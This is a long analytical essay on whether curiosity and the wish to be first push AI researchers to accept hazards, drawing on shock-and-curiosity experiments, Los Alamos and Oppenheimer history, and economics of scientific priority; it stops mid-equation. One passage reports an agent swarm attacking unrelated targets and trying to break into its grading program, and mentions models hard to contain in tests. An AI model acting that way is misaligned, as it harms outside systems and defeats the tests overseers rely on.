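# How curiosity and the wish to be first affect the risks AI researchers take

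## What the question is: motives, hazards and risky AI experiments

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems think their work could do great harm, but continue anyway. Commentators usually explain this by commercial rivalry, in which a company that waits loses customers and investors to one that does not. Scientists also have other reasons to continue, including curiosity and the wish to be first, which are both much older than the AI industry. How much these two motives add to the danger that AI researchers accept is an open question, and nobody appears to have measured the effect directly inside an AI company. The evidence comes largely from psychology, the economics of science and the history of physics, biology and computer security, and applies only partly to AI.

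Senior people in the AI industry share its critics' alarm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Legg and notes that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The essay, written by campaigners against the race to build superintelligence, concedes that the engineers calculate their figure while the AI researchers guess. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies,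 including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Four months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some insiders wanted training to stop.

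Most AI researchers are calmer than this. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and the 1,321 who answered one question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. The median was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that asking for such probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They put an open question to AI researchers in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 87% thought that AI's benefits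 at least balanced its risks. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can put 5% on extinction and still worry more about fraud. But 77% of the later survey's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion inside the leading companies.

Insiders mostly attribute the present speed of AI work to competition. *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described a race to the bottom spurred by commercial incentives. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. None of this rules out other motives, because people who petition a government for coordination have little reason to list their private ones. Insiders occasionally mention such motives, as Geoffrey Hinton,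 a pioneer of neural networks, did in 2015 when he spoke of the lure of discovery.

### Four motives in one decision

Curiosity is the wish to know something for its own sake. Priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. Credit is the reputation, jobs and prizes that follow from recognised work. A team can earn credit without priority, for instance by carefully confirming somebody else's result. Market competition is rivalry between companies for customers, investment and profit. A company without priority can still win the market by selling a better version of what another company discovered.

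Curiosity and the wish to be first are easy to confuse until a rival announces the result first. The researcher who was beaten still gets the answer, perhaps months early and without having to finish the work. Someone moved by curiosity alone should be pleased, so a researcher who is dismayed wanted something besides the answer.

In a working lab, the motives usually favor the same choice. Suppose a team must choose between starting a large training run on Friday and waiting three weeks for a security review. One engineer has spent a year on a new method and badly wants to see whether it works. A colleague has heard that another company is close to the same result. Their manager has promised customers a new model by spring. All three vote for Friday, and an outsider cannot tell from the vote whose reason mattered.

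Waiting has a drawback under each motive too. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the delay very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His comparison concerns the company's market position. For a researcher waiting on the run, the same six weeks put off an answer and gave rivals time to announce it first.

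### Project risk and hazard

Most of the large literature on "risk-taking in science" is about project risk, the chance that research fails and the researcher loses time or a career. It therefore doesn't settle how much hazard scientists will accept for the sake of discovery, where hazard is the chance that research harms people, including people outside the lab.

Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, trace the confusion to two meanings of "risk". The preventive sense is the possibility of a clearly bad event, which is what ethics boards mean when they ask what an experiment might do to its subjects. The speculative sense covers both good and bad surprises, and funding agencies use it when they promise to support risky research. Franzoni and Stephan adopt the speculative sense and compare a project to a lottery ticket. The researcher or funder pays to take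 part, and the outcome can be anything from nothing upwards. They treat research that injures a patient or threatens society as the exception.

A project that costs *c* and has a probability *p* of yielding something worth *V* is worth trying, on average, if *pV* is greater than *c*. As with a lottery ticket, the most that anyone can lose is *c*. Hazard adds a possible loss that may be far larger than *c* and that falls mainly on people who had no part in the project.

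A project can have high project risk and low hazard, or the reverse. A review that pools existing trials of a medical treatment has almost no project risk, as Franzoni and Stephan note, and it endangers nobody. A mathematician who spends ten years looking for a proof without finding it has taken a large project risk but also endangered nobody. In some research, the hazard depends on success. In 2011 the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka presented work on versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. Rozell (2020) opens *Dangerous Science* with this case and observes that research can be dangerous in its practice or in its results. Here the virus might escape, or the published method might help a terrorist. If the experiments had failed, there would have been no such virus and no method to publish. Similarly, an AI lab that avoids project risk by scaling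 up a method that has already worked is more likely to get a powerful model, along with any hazard the model brings.

Two works on scientific credit use "risky" to mean likely to fail. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) reports that in biomedicine and chemistry, winners of the most elite prizes introduce new chemicals and new relationships between them more often than typical scientists do. In the main model of *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), larger rewards for success spread high-risk research because successful labs give rise to new ones, even if no individual scientist changes course. This evidence suggests that credit can favour ambitious projects, but neither work tests whether it also makes scientists more willing to endanger strangers.

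Data on project risk could stand in for data on hazard if a taste for risk were a single trait. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) offers a hint that it is, since professors' willingness to take risks in their personal lives strongly predicted how risky they thought their own research was. But the paper also notes that what risk means to researchers needs more study, and a professor thinking of a rejected grant could have given the same answer as one thinking of an escaped virus.

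### Kinds of risky AI experiment

A risky AI experiment is the training, testing or release of an AI system when nobody can rule out serious harm to others. Release counts as an experiment here because, like a laboratory experiment, it can have effects that the system's makers did not foresee. The experiments discussed here happen mostly at frontier labs, the organisations that build the most capable AI systems.

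Training a much stronger model is the clearest example. Developers can predict some of what a new model will do, but they learn the rest by building and testing it. Mills' sources said recent internal models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests, so keeping a model off the market removes only part of the hazard.

Labs also let AI systems help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that it had drastically sped up progress since about that summer, and that it should go ahead "very carefully, if at all". The worry is that each generation shortens the time before the next, while the people who check the systems work no faster.

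A third practice is to give large groups of AI agents access to computers outside the lab. Agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the program that graded it. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but Amodei says the whole industry shares the fault, and so has little commercial reason to exaggerate it.

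Finally, a developer can release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, study it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Curiosity probably matters less here than in training, since the developer has already seen what the model can do. Credit may matter more, because other researchers use and cite models they can download.

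### A bookkeeping inequality

A simple inequality helps to keep the motives and the harms apart. It is an aid to thought and not a finding, and nobody has estimated its terms for a real lab. A researcher goes ahead if

K + R + M > s · q · H

K is the value to the researcher of knowing the answer, R is the credit they expect, and M is the money. The probability that the experiment causes harm is *q*, the size of that harm to everyone is H, and the share of it that the researcher bears or takes into account is *s*. K, R, M and H must all be in the same unit.

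Suppose an experiment has a probability *q* = 0.001 of causing a harm of H = 1,000,000, and the researcher gives that harm a thousandth of its full weight, so *s* = 0.001. To the researcher, the expected harm counts as 0.001 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1. Money worth 0.5 is not enough for the researcher to proceed. If knowing the answer is worth another 0.5, the gain equals the weighted harm. If the expected credit is also worth 0.5, the gain reaches 1.5 and the researcher proceeds. The expected harm to everyone is *q* · H = 1,000. Even if the experiment brought other people a benefit of 100, that harm would far exceed the total benefit, including the researcher's 1.5.

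In this example, curiosity and credit are tiny beside the harm, but they tip the decision because *s* is small. A researcher who weighed the harm twice as heavily, at *s* = 0.002, would count it as 2 and stop. A smaller *s* means a larger risk appetite, which is how much hazard someone knowingly accepts for a given gain.

A drive can also affect the decision without adding to the gain. Risk perception is how large someone believes the hazard to be, and a researcher who longs for a result may underestimate *q*. If they estimate it at 0.0004, the felt cost falls to 0.4 and the money alone outweighs it, while the true expected harm stays at 1,000. Haste, by contrast, changes the real probability. Suppose a team skips some checks to publish first, which doubles *q* to 0.002. If its members notice, the felt cost rises to 2 and exceeds their gain of 1.5. If they do not notice, they proceed, and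 the expected harm doubles to 2,000.

This third route exists only if *q* depends on what researchers do. Amodei insists that it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that careful training, testing and restraint can make the risks very small. His 10–25% figure is for AI as a whole, while *q* in the inequality is for a single experiment, so surveys about AI in general don't give a value for it.

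The inequality leaves out that labs decide in groups and that many researchers care about benefits to others, such as the medical advances that Amodei gives as his reason for entering the field. A researcher who weighted the benefit of 100 by the same thousandth would add only 0.1 to the left side, but one who expected AI to cure most major diseases would add far more. The inequality also doesn't show what happens when a researcher believes that a rival will run the experiment anyway. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Elon Musk reasoning this way about joining the AI race. The belief lowers the harm that the researcher's own run seems to add, and it makes being first more urgent because a rival is close. But it should weaken curiosity as a reason for haste, because a curious person could wait for the rival's answer, unless the rival keeps it secret.

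### Settings that help to separate the motives

At a frontier lab, a striking result satisfies curiosity, brings credit and attracts investors. The effects of these motives are therefore easier to separate in places where one of them is weak or absent.

University researchers compete for credit, and most have nothing to sell. The two H5N1 studies had funding from the US National Institutes of Health, a public agency, and neither team was competing for customers. If such scientists accept serious hazards, market competition cannot be the whole explanation. Academic research still has some commercial motives, because universities hold patents and professors start companies. The virologists also had a public-health purpose, which was to learn how easily the virus could become a greater threat in nature.

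Wartime projects have no customers and often cannot publish openly. At Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, scientists could not immediately win public credit for their discoveries. But fear of an enemy also strongly motivated them, and some AI researchers now cite a similar fear of China. AI labs without products are a closer match in subject and staff, but most still need donors or investors, and impressive discoveries help attract them.

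None of these settings separates curiosity from the wish for credit. The most useful comparison for that would be between teams in one frontier lab that have the same pay and product deadlines but different freedom to publish. If the teams with more freedom to publish cut more corners, the wish for credit would be the likelier cause. If all the teams cut corners equally, the likelier causes would be curiosity, money or the deadlines.

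## How wanting to know changes the risks people accept

Nobody appears to have compared AI teams in this way, so the best evidence on curiosity by itself comes from psychology laboratories, where experimenters can remove money, credit and rivals from a decision and test what people will accept just to learn an answer. In several studies, people had to risk an electric shock to find out.

### Pens that might give a shock

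Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested whether people would expose themselves to something unpleasant just to end their uncertainty about it. In the best-known experiments, college students who thought they were waiting for a study to begin were free to click some pens on the table, supposedly left over from earlier research. A few of the pens gave a shock of about 60 volts, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016).

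In the first study, half of the students had pens marked with a green dot if they were ordinary and a red dot if they gave a shock. The other half had only pens with yellow dots, which could be either kind. Students clicked 51% of the pens when they did not know the outcome and 30% when they did, according to Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*.

Boredom can't explain the difference, since both groups had the same dull wait. But a wish to try one pen of each kind might, because that took only two clicks when the dots were informative and probably more when they were not. Hsee and Ruan therefore ran a second study in which everyone had ten green pens, ten red pens and ten yellow ones. Anyone who wanted to try each kind could stop after clicking one green pen and one red pen. Participants clicked 42% of the yellow pens and only 14% of the pens whose outcome they already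 knew. The green pens were harmless, so people were choosing pens that might hurt over pens they knew were safe.

According to Chicago Booth Review, people who faced uncertainty and acted to end it reported feeling worse overall than people who had known the outcomes from the start. The effect also appeared when Hsee and Ruan replaced the shocks with disgusting pictures of insects or the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard.

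One explanation is that people can want an answer without expecting to like it. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020), in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, borrow the idea of incentive salience from research on food and drugs. Incentive salience is an urge towards a reward that can be strong even when the reward brings no pleasure, as in addiction. If curiosity works like this, the urge should be strongest when the answer is available immediately. One set of studies they describe offers a little evidence for this: people were more willing to eavesdrop on unflattering talk about themselves if they could hear it at once.

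A newer experiment shows the same split between wanting and liking. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026), 38 people inflated a cartoon balloon for points. A bigger balloon was worth more, but it burst if it passed a limit that changed at random every round. After winning a round, players could ask how much further they could have gone, though they usually had to wait a few seconds for the answer. The answer was useless for the next round and nearly always showed that they had missed some points. Players asked for it in 52% of the rounds they won, and felt worse afterwards.

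A weakness of shock studies is that participants may be curious about the shock itself. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people could give themselves several types of shock, including one of unpredictable strength. They showed no clear preference for the unpredictable one, though curiosity about the outcome would predict one. But a large majority tried every type, and many told interviewers that they had wanted to know what the shocks felt like. Hsee and Ruan's second study largely avoids this problem, because anyone who wanted to feel a shock could be sure of getting one from the red pens.

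### A magic trick with a price

The pen experiments show that uncertainty draws people towards possible harm, but not how much more harm a person will risk as curiosity grows. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (2020), Lau, Ozono and colleagues designed a task that comes closer to measuring this.

Each round began with a silent video of a magic trick, which lasted about 22 seconds on average. The participant rated from 1 to 7 how curious they were to see the solution. A wheel of fortune then appeared, with slices showing the chances of winning and losing. The chance of losing ranged from one in six to five in six. After seeing the odds, the participant chose whether to gamble. A win earned a token that might let them see the secret after the experiment, a loss earned a token that might lengthen an electric shock at the end, and declining earned neither.

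In other rounds a picture of food replaced the trick, and participants had agreed not to eat for two hours beforehand. They wore electrodes throughout, and the team had already given each person sample shocks to find the strongest that was uncomfortable but not painful. Nobody received a shock for losing, but most participants seem to have believed they could. In the later experiments, where the team asked, 89% rated their expectation of a shock at 3 or more out of 5.

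At a given risk of a shock, the 32 participants in the first experiment gambled more often on tricks they were more curious about. Each extra unit of rated curiosity multiplied the odds of accepting the gamble by 3.185. The team centred the ratings on their average and reported no other rescaling, so one unit is presumably one point on the seven-point scale.

The odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing. If a person accepts 30% of gambles at a certain level of curiosity and a certain risk of a shock, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. With the same risk, one more point of curiosity raises the odds to 0.43 × 3.185, or about 1.37, and the chance of accepting to 1.37/2.37, or about 58%.

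That figure is at the high end. When Lau and colleagues analysed tricks and food together, the odds ratio was 2.110, which would raise 30% only to about 47%. Food alone had given 3.145, so the lower combined figure probably reflects how the team fitted the statistical models rather than a weaker pull from food. The combined ratio was 3.947 in a second experiment with 29 people and 2.121 among 61 people who did the task in a brain scanner. In the scanner, hunger influenced people more than curiosity did, possibly because the longer preparation had made them hungrier. The effect went in the same direction every time, but its exact size is uncertain.

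About half of the people in the scanner saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks, and the team found no sign that this changed how often people gambled, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to magic. But the experimenters measured people's curiosity rather than controlling it, and a trick that aroused more curiosity may also have been more entertaining or surprising. Hsee and Ruan's experiment with pens is stronger evidence that curiosity causes people to take risks, because the experimenters controlled who knew the outcome. Lau and colleagues provide better evidence on how willingness to gamble changes with how curious people are.

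The scans suggest that answers attract people in much the way food does. Brain regions that respond to rewards were more active when participants accepted a gamble than when they refused, whether the gamble involved tricks, trivia or food. Lau and colleagues caution that these regions have other functions too, so the scans cannot prove that an urge like hunger drove the choice.

### Appetite for risk, with the odds in plain view

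A curious person might take more risks because they have become more willing to accept them or because they now underestimate them. The difference matters for AI labs, because better information about a hazard could correct an underestimate but would do little to change how much risk someone is willing to accept.

Lau and colleagues used their second experiment to tell these explanations apart. The 29 participants saw the trick and the wheel as before, but estimated their chance of winning or losing before they decided whether to gamble. Their estimates closely tracked the odds on the wheel. Curiosity again made people more likely to gamble, but it made no detectable difference to their estimates. A statistical comparison favoured a model of the estimates without curiosity over one that included it by about 175 to 1. In terms of the earlier inequality, curiosity in this task raised the value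 of knowing but did not change the estimated probability of harm.

The wheel displayed the odds, so participants had little room to fool themselves about the risk. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that curiosity can raise the risk people accept even when they understand the odds perfectly well. AI researchers aren't shown the odds, and even experts' estimates of the danger from a new system differ enormously, so wishful thinking could distort their judgment of the risk far more.

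Curiosity might also make people generally reckless, so that an engineer eager for a result becomes careless about everything else. An article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported a similar effect: participants who had been made curious by a writing task leaned more towards an indulgent gym over an ordinary one. The study had 197 participants, and Data Colada, a blog that checks published findings in behavioural science, repeated it with 3,007.

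Data Colada found a confound in the original materials, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. Before choosing between the two gyms, the curious group was told to get into an exploratory mood, open to learning and trying new things, and to let that mood guide their decision. The indulgent gym was the more unusual one, so these instructions alone could have led people to choose it. Data Colada gave the instructions to half of its participants and left them out for the other half. The effect appeared only with the instructions, although the writing task had made people more curious in both cases. More people dropped out of the curious group than the control group, so the random assignment was imperfect.

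Data Colada tested a different study, so its result does not undermine Hsee and Ruan's findings. A hypothetical gym membership is also very different from a hazard. But the result suggests that curiosity affects the choice that leads to the answer, not unrelated ones. A curious researcher might store chemicals as carefully as anyone else and still resent a three-week security review because it delays the answer.

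### People underestimate their own curiosity

Many safety plans depend on a team's promise to halt an experiment if a certain warning sign appears. The team makes this promise before the experiment has become interesting, so the promise is less reliable if people misjudge how curious they will be.

Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023), in *Metacognition of curiosity*, used an online card game to test how well people predict their own curiosity. In each round a card lay face down for five seconds, and certain cards won points. Players could turn the card over early, though sometimes they lost 10 or 20 points for doing so. Looking early could not change the card or shorten the round. Before each block of eight rounds, players predicted how often they would look. Across five experiments with 243 people, they looked about 6.6 percentage points more often than they had predicted. The error persisted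 with practice, over as many as 18 blocks.

Kim and colleagues also describe an older, unpublished study by George Loewenstein and others, in which people tried some trivia questions and then chose between the answers and a candy bar. Another group saw only a sample question and predicted which they would choose. More people in the first group chose the answers than the second group's predictions suggested. Both findings fit the idea that an answer seems less tempting before people become curious about the question.

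Making a prediction may also restrain people slightly. In another experiment, with 336 people, Kim and colleagues asked some players to predict how often they would look, and those players looked less often than the others. A lab could borrow the idea by having researchers write down, before a training run, which results would make them stop. But the evidence comes from a single artificial game played for a few points, and the effect might not last through months of work on a question the researchers care about.

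### From a student's shock to a stranger's harm

Hsee himself asked in Chicago Booth Review whether people develop things such as new weapons of mass destruction partly to satisfy curiosity, "without sufficient attention to potential risks". The question is reasonable, but his experiments cannot show whether people do this.

The shock studies were small, and most participants were students. The shocks were mild, and the students could reasonably assume that a university would not let them come to serious harm. A person who would risk brief discomfort to learn how a trick works might still refuse to accept a small chance of killing someone to answer a great scientific question. The experiments tested only a narrow range of harm, so applying their odds ratio to a catastrophe would be guesswork.

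A bigger difference is that participants in these studies bore all the harm themselves, whereas most of the harm from AI research would fall on strangers. Some people take more care with others' safety than with their own, and some take less, so it is hard to say whether the laboratory results overstate or understate the danger. An experiment in which participants could get an answer by letting someone else be shocked would help, but none of the studies described here offered that choice.

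Scientists also differ from students who happen to see a magic trick. They have chosen a career of asking questions, and Hsee and Ruan call science "a community with high curiosity". Their curiosity may also last longer. FitzGibbon and colleagues point out that eating ends hunger, while an answer often raises questions that start another search. But scientists also have training, colleagues and rules that a student alone with a box of pens does not. Watching scientists make such decisions would be the best way to find out which differences matter. The closest substitute is what the physicists who built nuclear weapons said about their own decisions.

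### Why physicists stayed at Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. He had joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the weapon first, and he wanted to deter Hitler from using it. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, and he later asked himself why they had stayed.

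Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason scientists gave for continuing to work on the atomic bomb was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They were eager to find out whether their calculations and predictions were right. They did not dismiss the moral question, but thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. This left very little time for debate, since the test took place on 16 July 1945 and Hiroshima was bombed three weeks later.

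Rotblat also gives other reasons why scientists stayed on the project. Some accepted the argument that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and they put off their objections until peace came. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers. Rotblat describes all of these people as a minority of scientists who had a social conscience. The majority, in his view, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. His remark about curiosity therefore concerns the minority who felt some need to justify staying, and he does not say what moved everyone else.

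His evidence is also informal, and he gives no numbers. The authorities forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving once he had announced his decision, so he relied on conversations from before then and from much later. People explaining their part in building a weapon might also prefer to cite curiosity rather than ambition or indifference, because it sounds more innocent.

Historians have found that Rotblat simplified his account of why he left the project. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, notes that the story became public only in 1985, and that Rotblat warned at first that he had left out personal matters which might be important. His wife was trapped in occupied Poland. Wellerstein also reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the British partly pushed him out. They were in a dispute with General Leslie Groves, the American head of the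 project, over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris. Removing non-British members from the British team would have simplified that dispute, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the departure far more complicated than Rotblat's moralistic account, "but no less noble".

Rotblat's account of a dinner in March 1944 may have confused readers about why he left. He wrote that Groves shocked him there by saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. But Rotblat stayed for about eight more months. According to a 2005 article in The New York Review of Books, he explained in emails near the end of his life that the news about Germany, not the dinner, had made him leave.

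These doubts are about why Rotblat left. They don't show that he was wrong about why his colleagues stayed, but they make him a less reliable witness to motives in general. A more direct problem for his account is that his colleagues may not have known, as he did, that Germany's bomb effort had failed. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris, who has written about Groves, says Groves tried to limit that news so that the scientists would keep working. Anyone who still feared a German bomb in December 1944 had a reason to stay other than curiosity.

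Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that excuse. Even then, *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) points out, serious questions about the bomb arose among the project's scientists only shortly before Hiroshima. The war with Japan was still a reason to continue, but not the one that had brought many of them to the project. According to an article in CERN Courier, it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make such a weapon.

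According to the same article, physicists had little doubt in 1944 that the bombs would work. This seems to conflict with the idea that they stayed to find out. But a person can be fairly sure of a result and still long to see it, and a test would also show how closely the calculations matched the explosion. If incentive salience explains curiosity, the urge to find out would have been strongest in the last weeks, when the answer was close.

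Rotblat's account suggests that curiosity can keep some people doing dangerous work even without customers or publications, since physicists had begun to keep their fission results secret in 1939–40. But fear for their careers and the wish to end the war were also present throughout, and no one can now measure how much each motive contributed.

### "Technically sweet"

The best-known statement about scientific temptation comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the Second World War and later chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. He made it in 1954, at a government hearing on whether to trust him with secrets. Polenberg (2002) reproduces his testimony in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

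The remark concerned the hydrogen bomb, which scientists expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and in October the committee met to consider a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members agreed that the United States should not take the initiative. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote that the weapon was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer signed a milder statement expressing hope that American restraint would set an example. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success, and Oppenheimer insisted at the hearing that the members' objection was that they disliked the weapon, "not that it couldn't be made".

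President Truman overruled them in January 1950, but work on the hydrogen bomb went badly. The existing design used the heat of an atomic bomb to ignite a form of hydrogen, and the fuel seemed likely to lose heat too quickly. Adding tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, would help, but making enough of it might mean giving up a hundred or more ordinary atomic bombs for each hydrogen bomb. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with a design that used X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel instead of simply heating it. Galison and Bernstein write that many of the technical obstacles disappeared at once.

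Oppenheimer had this change in mind when he testified that if a thing is "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. He doubted that the committee's 1949 report would have had the same tone if its members had known what they knew by early 1951, although he expected some of them to disagree.

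If he was right, an elegant design can weaken an objection that has nothing to do with whether the design works. The bomb was no less destructive in 1951 than in 1949. Galison and Bernstein agree that some physicists found the new design attractive for purely technical reasons. Similarly, in the magic-trick experiment, people accepted the same chance of a shock more often when they wanted the answer more. But by 1951 the physicists also had other reasons to change their minds.

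Soviet rivalry was also a factor in physicists' support for the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer testified that if his committee had had the later technical knowledge, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going ahead at full speed. If American physicists could find the new design, Soviet physicists could too, so the discovery made the work more attractive and the race more frightening. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist, had opposed the bomb but said he would work on it if the Soviets might get it first. He joined once the new design appeared. A breakthrough at a frontier AI lab could similarly excite the researchers who made it and make them worry that a rival may be close.

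Another reason was that by 1951 Truman had already ordered the attempt, so scientists who joined were no longer choosing whether it would happen. Oppenheimer said that after the 1949 report the committee never again raised the moral questions or challenged the basic decision.

Oppenheimer also had a strong personal interest in how he told the story. His accusers claimed that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, and several scientists doubted that he had supported it even after the breakthrough. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that he conceded under cross-examination that the 1949 statement had opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort. He stood to benefit from suggesting that his opposition would have softened if a good design had existed at the time.

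His earlier changes of mind also count against a purely technical explanation. According to Galison and Bernstein, he endorsed research on the weapon during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, supported it with some doubts from early 1947 and turned against it again after the Soviet test. None of these shifts followed an elegant new design. Galison and Bernstein also warn that historians have relied too much on the hearing, which makes the scientists look like two fixed camps. The "technically sweet" remark is good evidence that an experienced scientist recognised the temptation in himself and his colleagues, but weaker evidence that it determined what they did.

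### Curiosity about dangers

Curiosity can also make research safer, because people want to know about dangers. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe research in which people chose to look at pictures of wounds, war or natural threats at least 30% of the time, even when neutral or pleasant pictures were available. In another study they cite, people became more curious as the outcome became more uncertain, whether they stood to gain or to lose. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* reports that deliberately choosing images of death, violence or harm activates some of the same brain regions as ordinary curiosity. These studies suggest that people are curious about bad news as well as good, so curiosity may help researchers find flaws even in projects they cherish.

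The hydrogen bomb is an early example. When Teller first studied the idea in 1942, his rough equations suggested that the explosion might set off a catastrophic reaction among the light elements in the earth's crust. By the time Oppenheimer hosted a meeting at Berkeley that summer, more realistic calculations indicated that a bomb would not do this, according to Galison and Bernstein. The physicists who found the weapon fascinating also noticed the danger and checked it. A less inquisitive group might have missed it. It also helped that they could check on paper, where a mistake would harm nobody until someone built a bomb.

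Some dangers are harder to study safely than others. In the H5N1 work and in the training of stronger AI models, researchers would run the same experiment whether they were curious about the hazard or about the result. Curiosity reduces a danger only if studying it is safer than the danger itself and people are willing to act on what they find.

An attempt to rule out a danger can end in helping to create it, as Bethe's did. He began working on thermonuclear reactions in the summer of 1950, mainly hoping to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, according to Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He thought a conclusive proof would give the United States the greatest security it could have. Less than a year later Teller and Ulam had a design for the bomb, and Bethe went to work on it.

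## How rewards for being first shorten the time spent on care

Los Alamos is a poor place to study the wish to be first because its work was secret. Most scientists publish, and their careers depend partly on publishing before anyone else. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have measured how this affects the quality of research among biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. Their results are good evidence that the wish to be first makes scientists hurry. They are only indirect evidence that it makes research more dangerous, because hasty work in this field mostly wastes money and time.

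### Why science pays the first finder

A scientist who publishes a discovery gives it away, because anyone can then use it. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that the discoverer keeps only one thing like a property right, "the recognition by others" of their part in the result. Hill and Stein (2025) quote this passage in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* and explain that credit gives scientists another reason to do basic research, which markets tend to supply too little of because it rarely yields anything to sell. Scientists can claim the credit only by publishing, which lets others build on their discoveries. A large reward for being first also encourages intense effort on difficult problems.

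Rewarding the runner-up is harder because, once the first paper is out, a second team cannot prove that it would have found the answer without reading that paper. Hill and Stein (2023), in a draft of *Scooped!*, take this point from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, who used it to explain why so much credit might go to whoever finishes first.

The drawback of giving credit to whoever publishes first is that each extra week of checking gives a rival another week to publish. The scientist bears that risk, while much of the benefit of the check goes to people who later rely on the result. In the nineteenth century, biologists named each species after whoever described it first, and Charles Darwin complained that the custom rewarded "hasty and careless work", as Hill and Stein (2025) note in *Race to the Bottom*. Darwin cared about being first too, and was distraught when Alfred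 Wallace sent him a manuscript that closely resembled his own unpublished theory of evolution.

Many scientists worry about being scooped, meaning that a rival announces the same result first. In a 1974 survey that Hill and Stein cite, nearly two-thirds of scientists said this had happened to them at least once, and a third were moderately to very concerned that it would happen to their current work.

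### Choosing when to stop

Hill and Stein built a mathematical model of this pressure. Two scientists work separately on the same idea, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started, for example by trying to grow a protein crystal, and a larger investment makes success more likely. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work before publishing.

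Longer work improves the quality of the result, though each extra month adds less than the one before. The project also has a potential, which is how much the result would matter to other scientists if someone did the work perfectly. Credit depends on potential multiplied by quality, and the first to finish gets a larger share of it than the second. The scientist chooses the working time *m* that maximises

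e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [πa + (1 − π)b]

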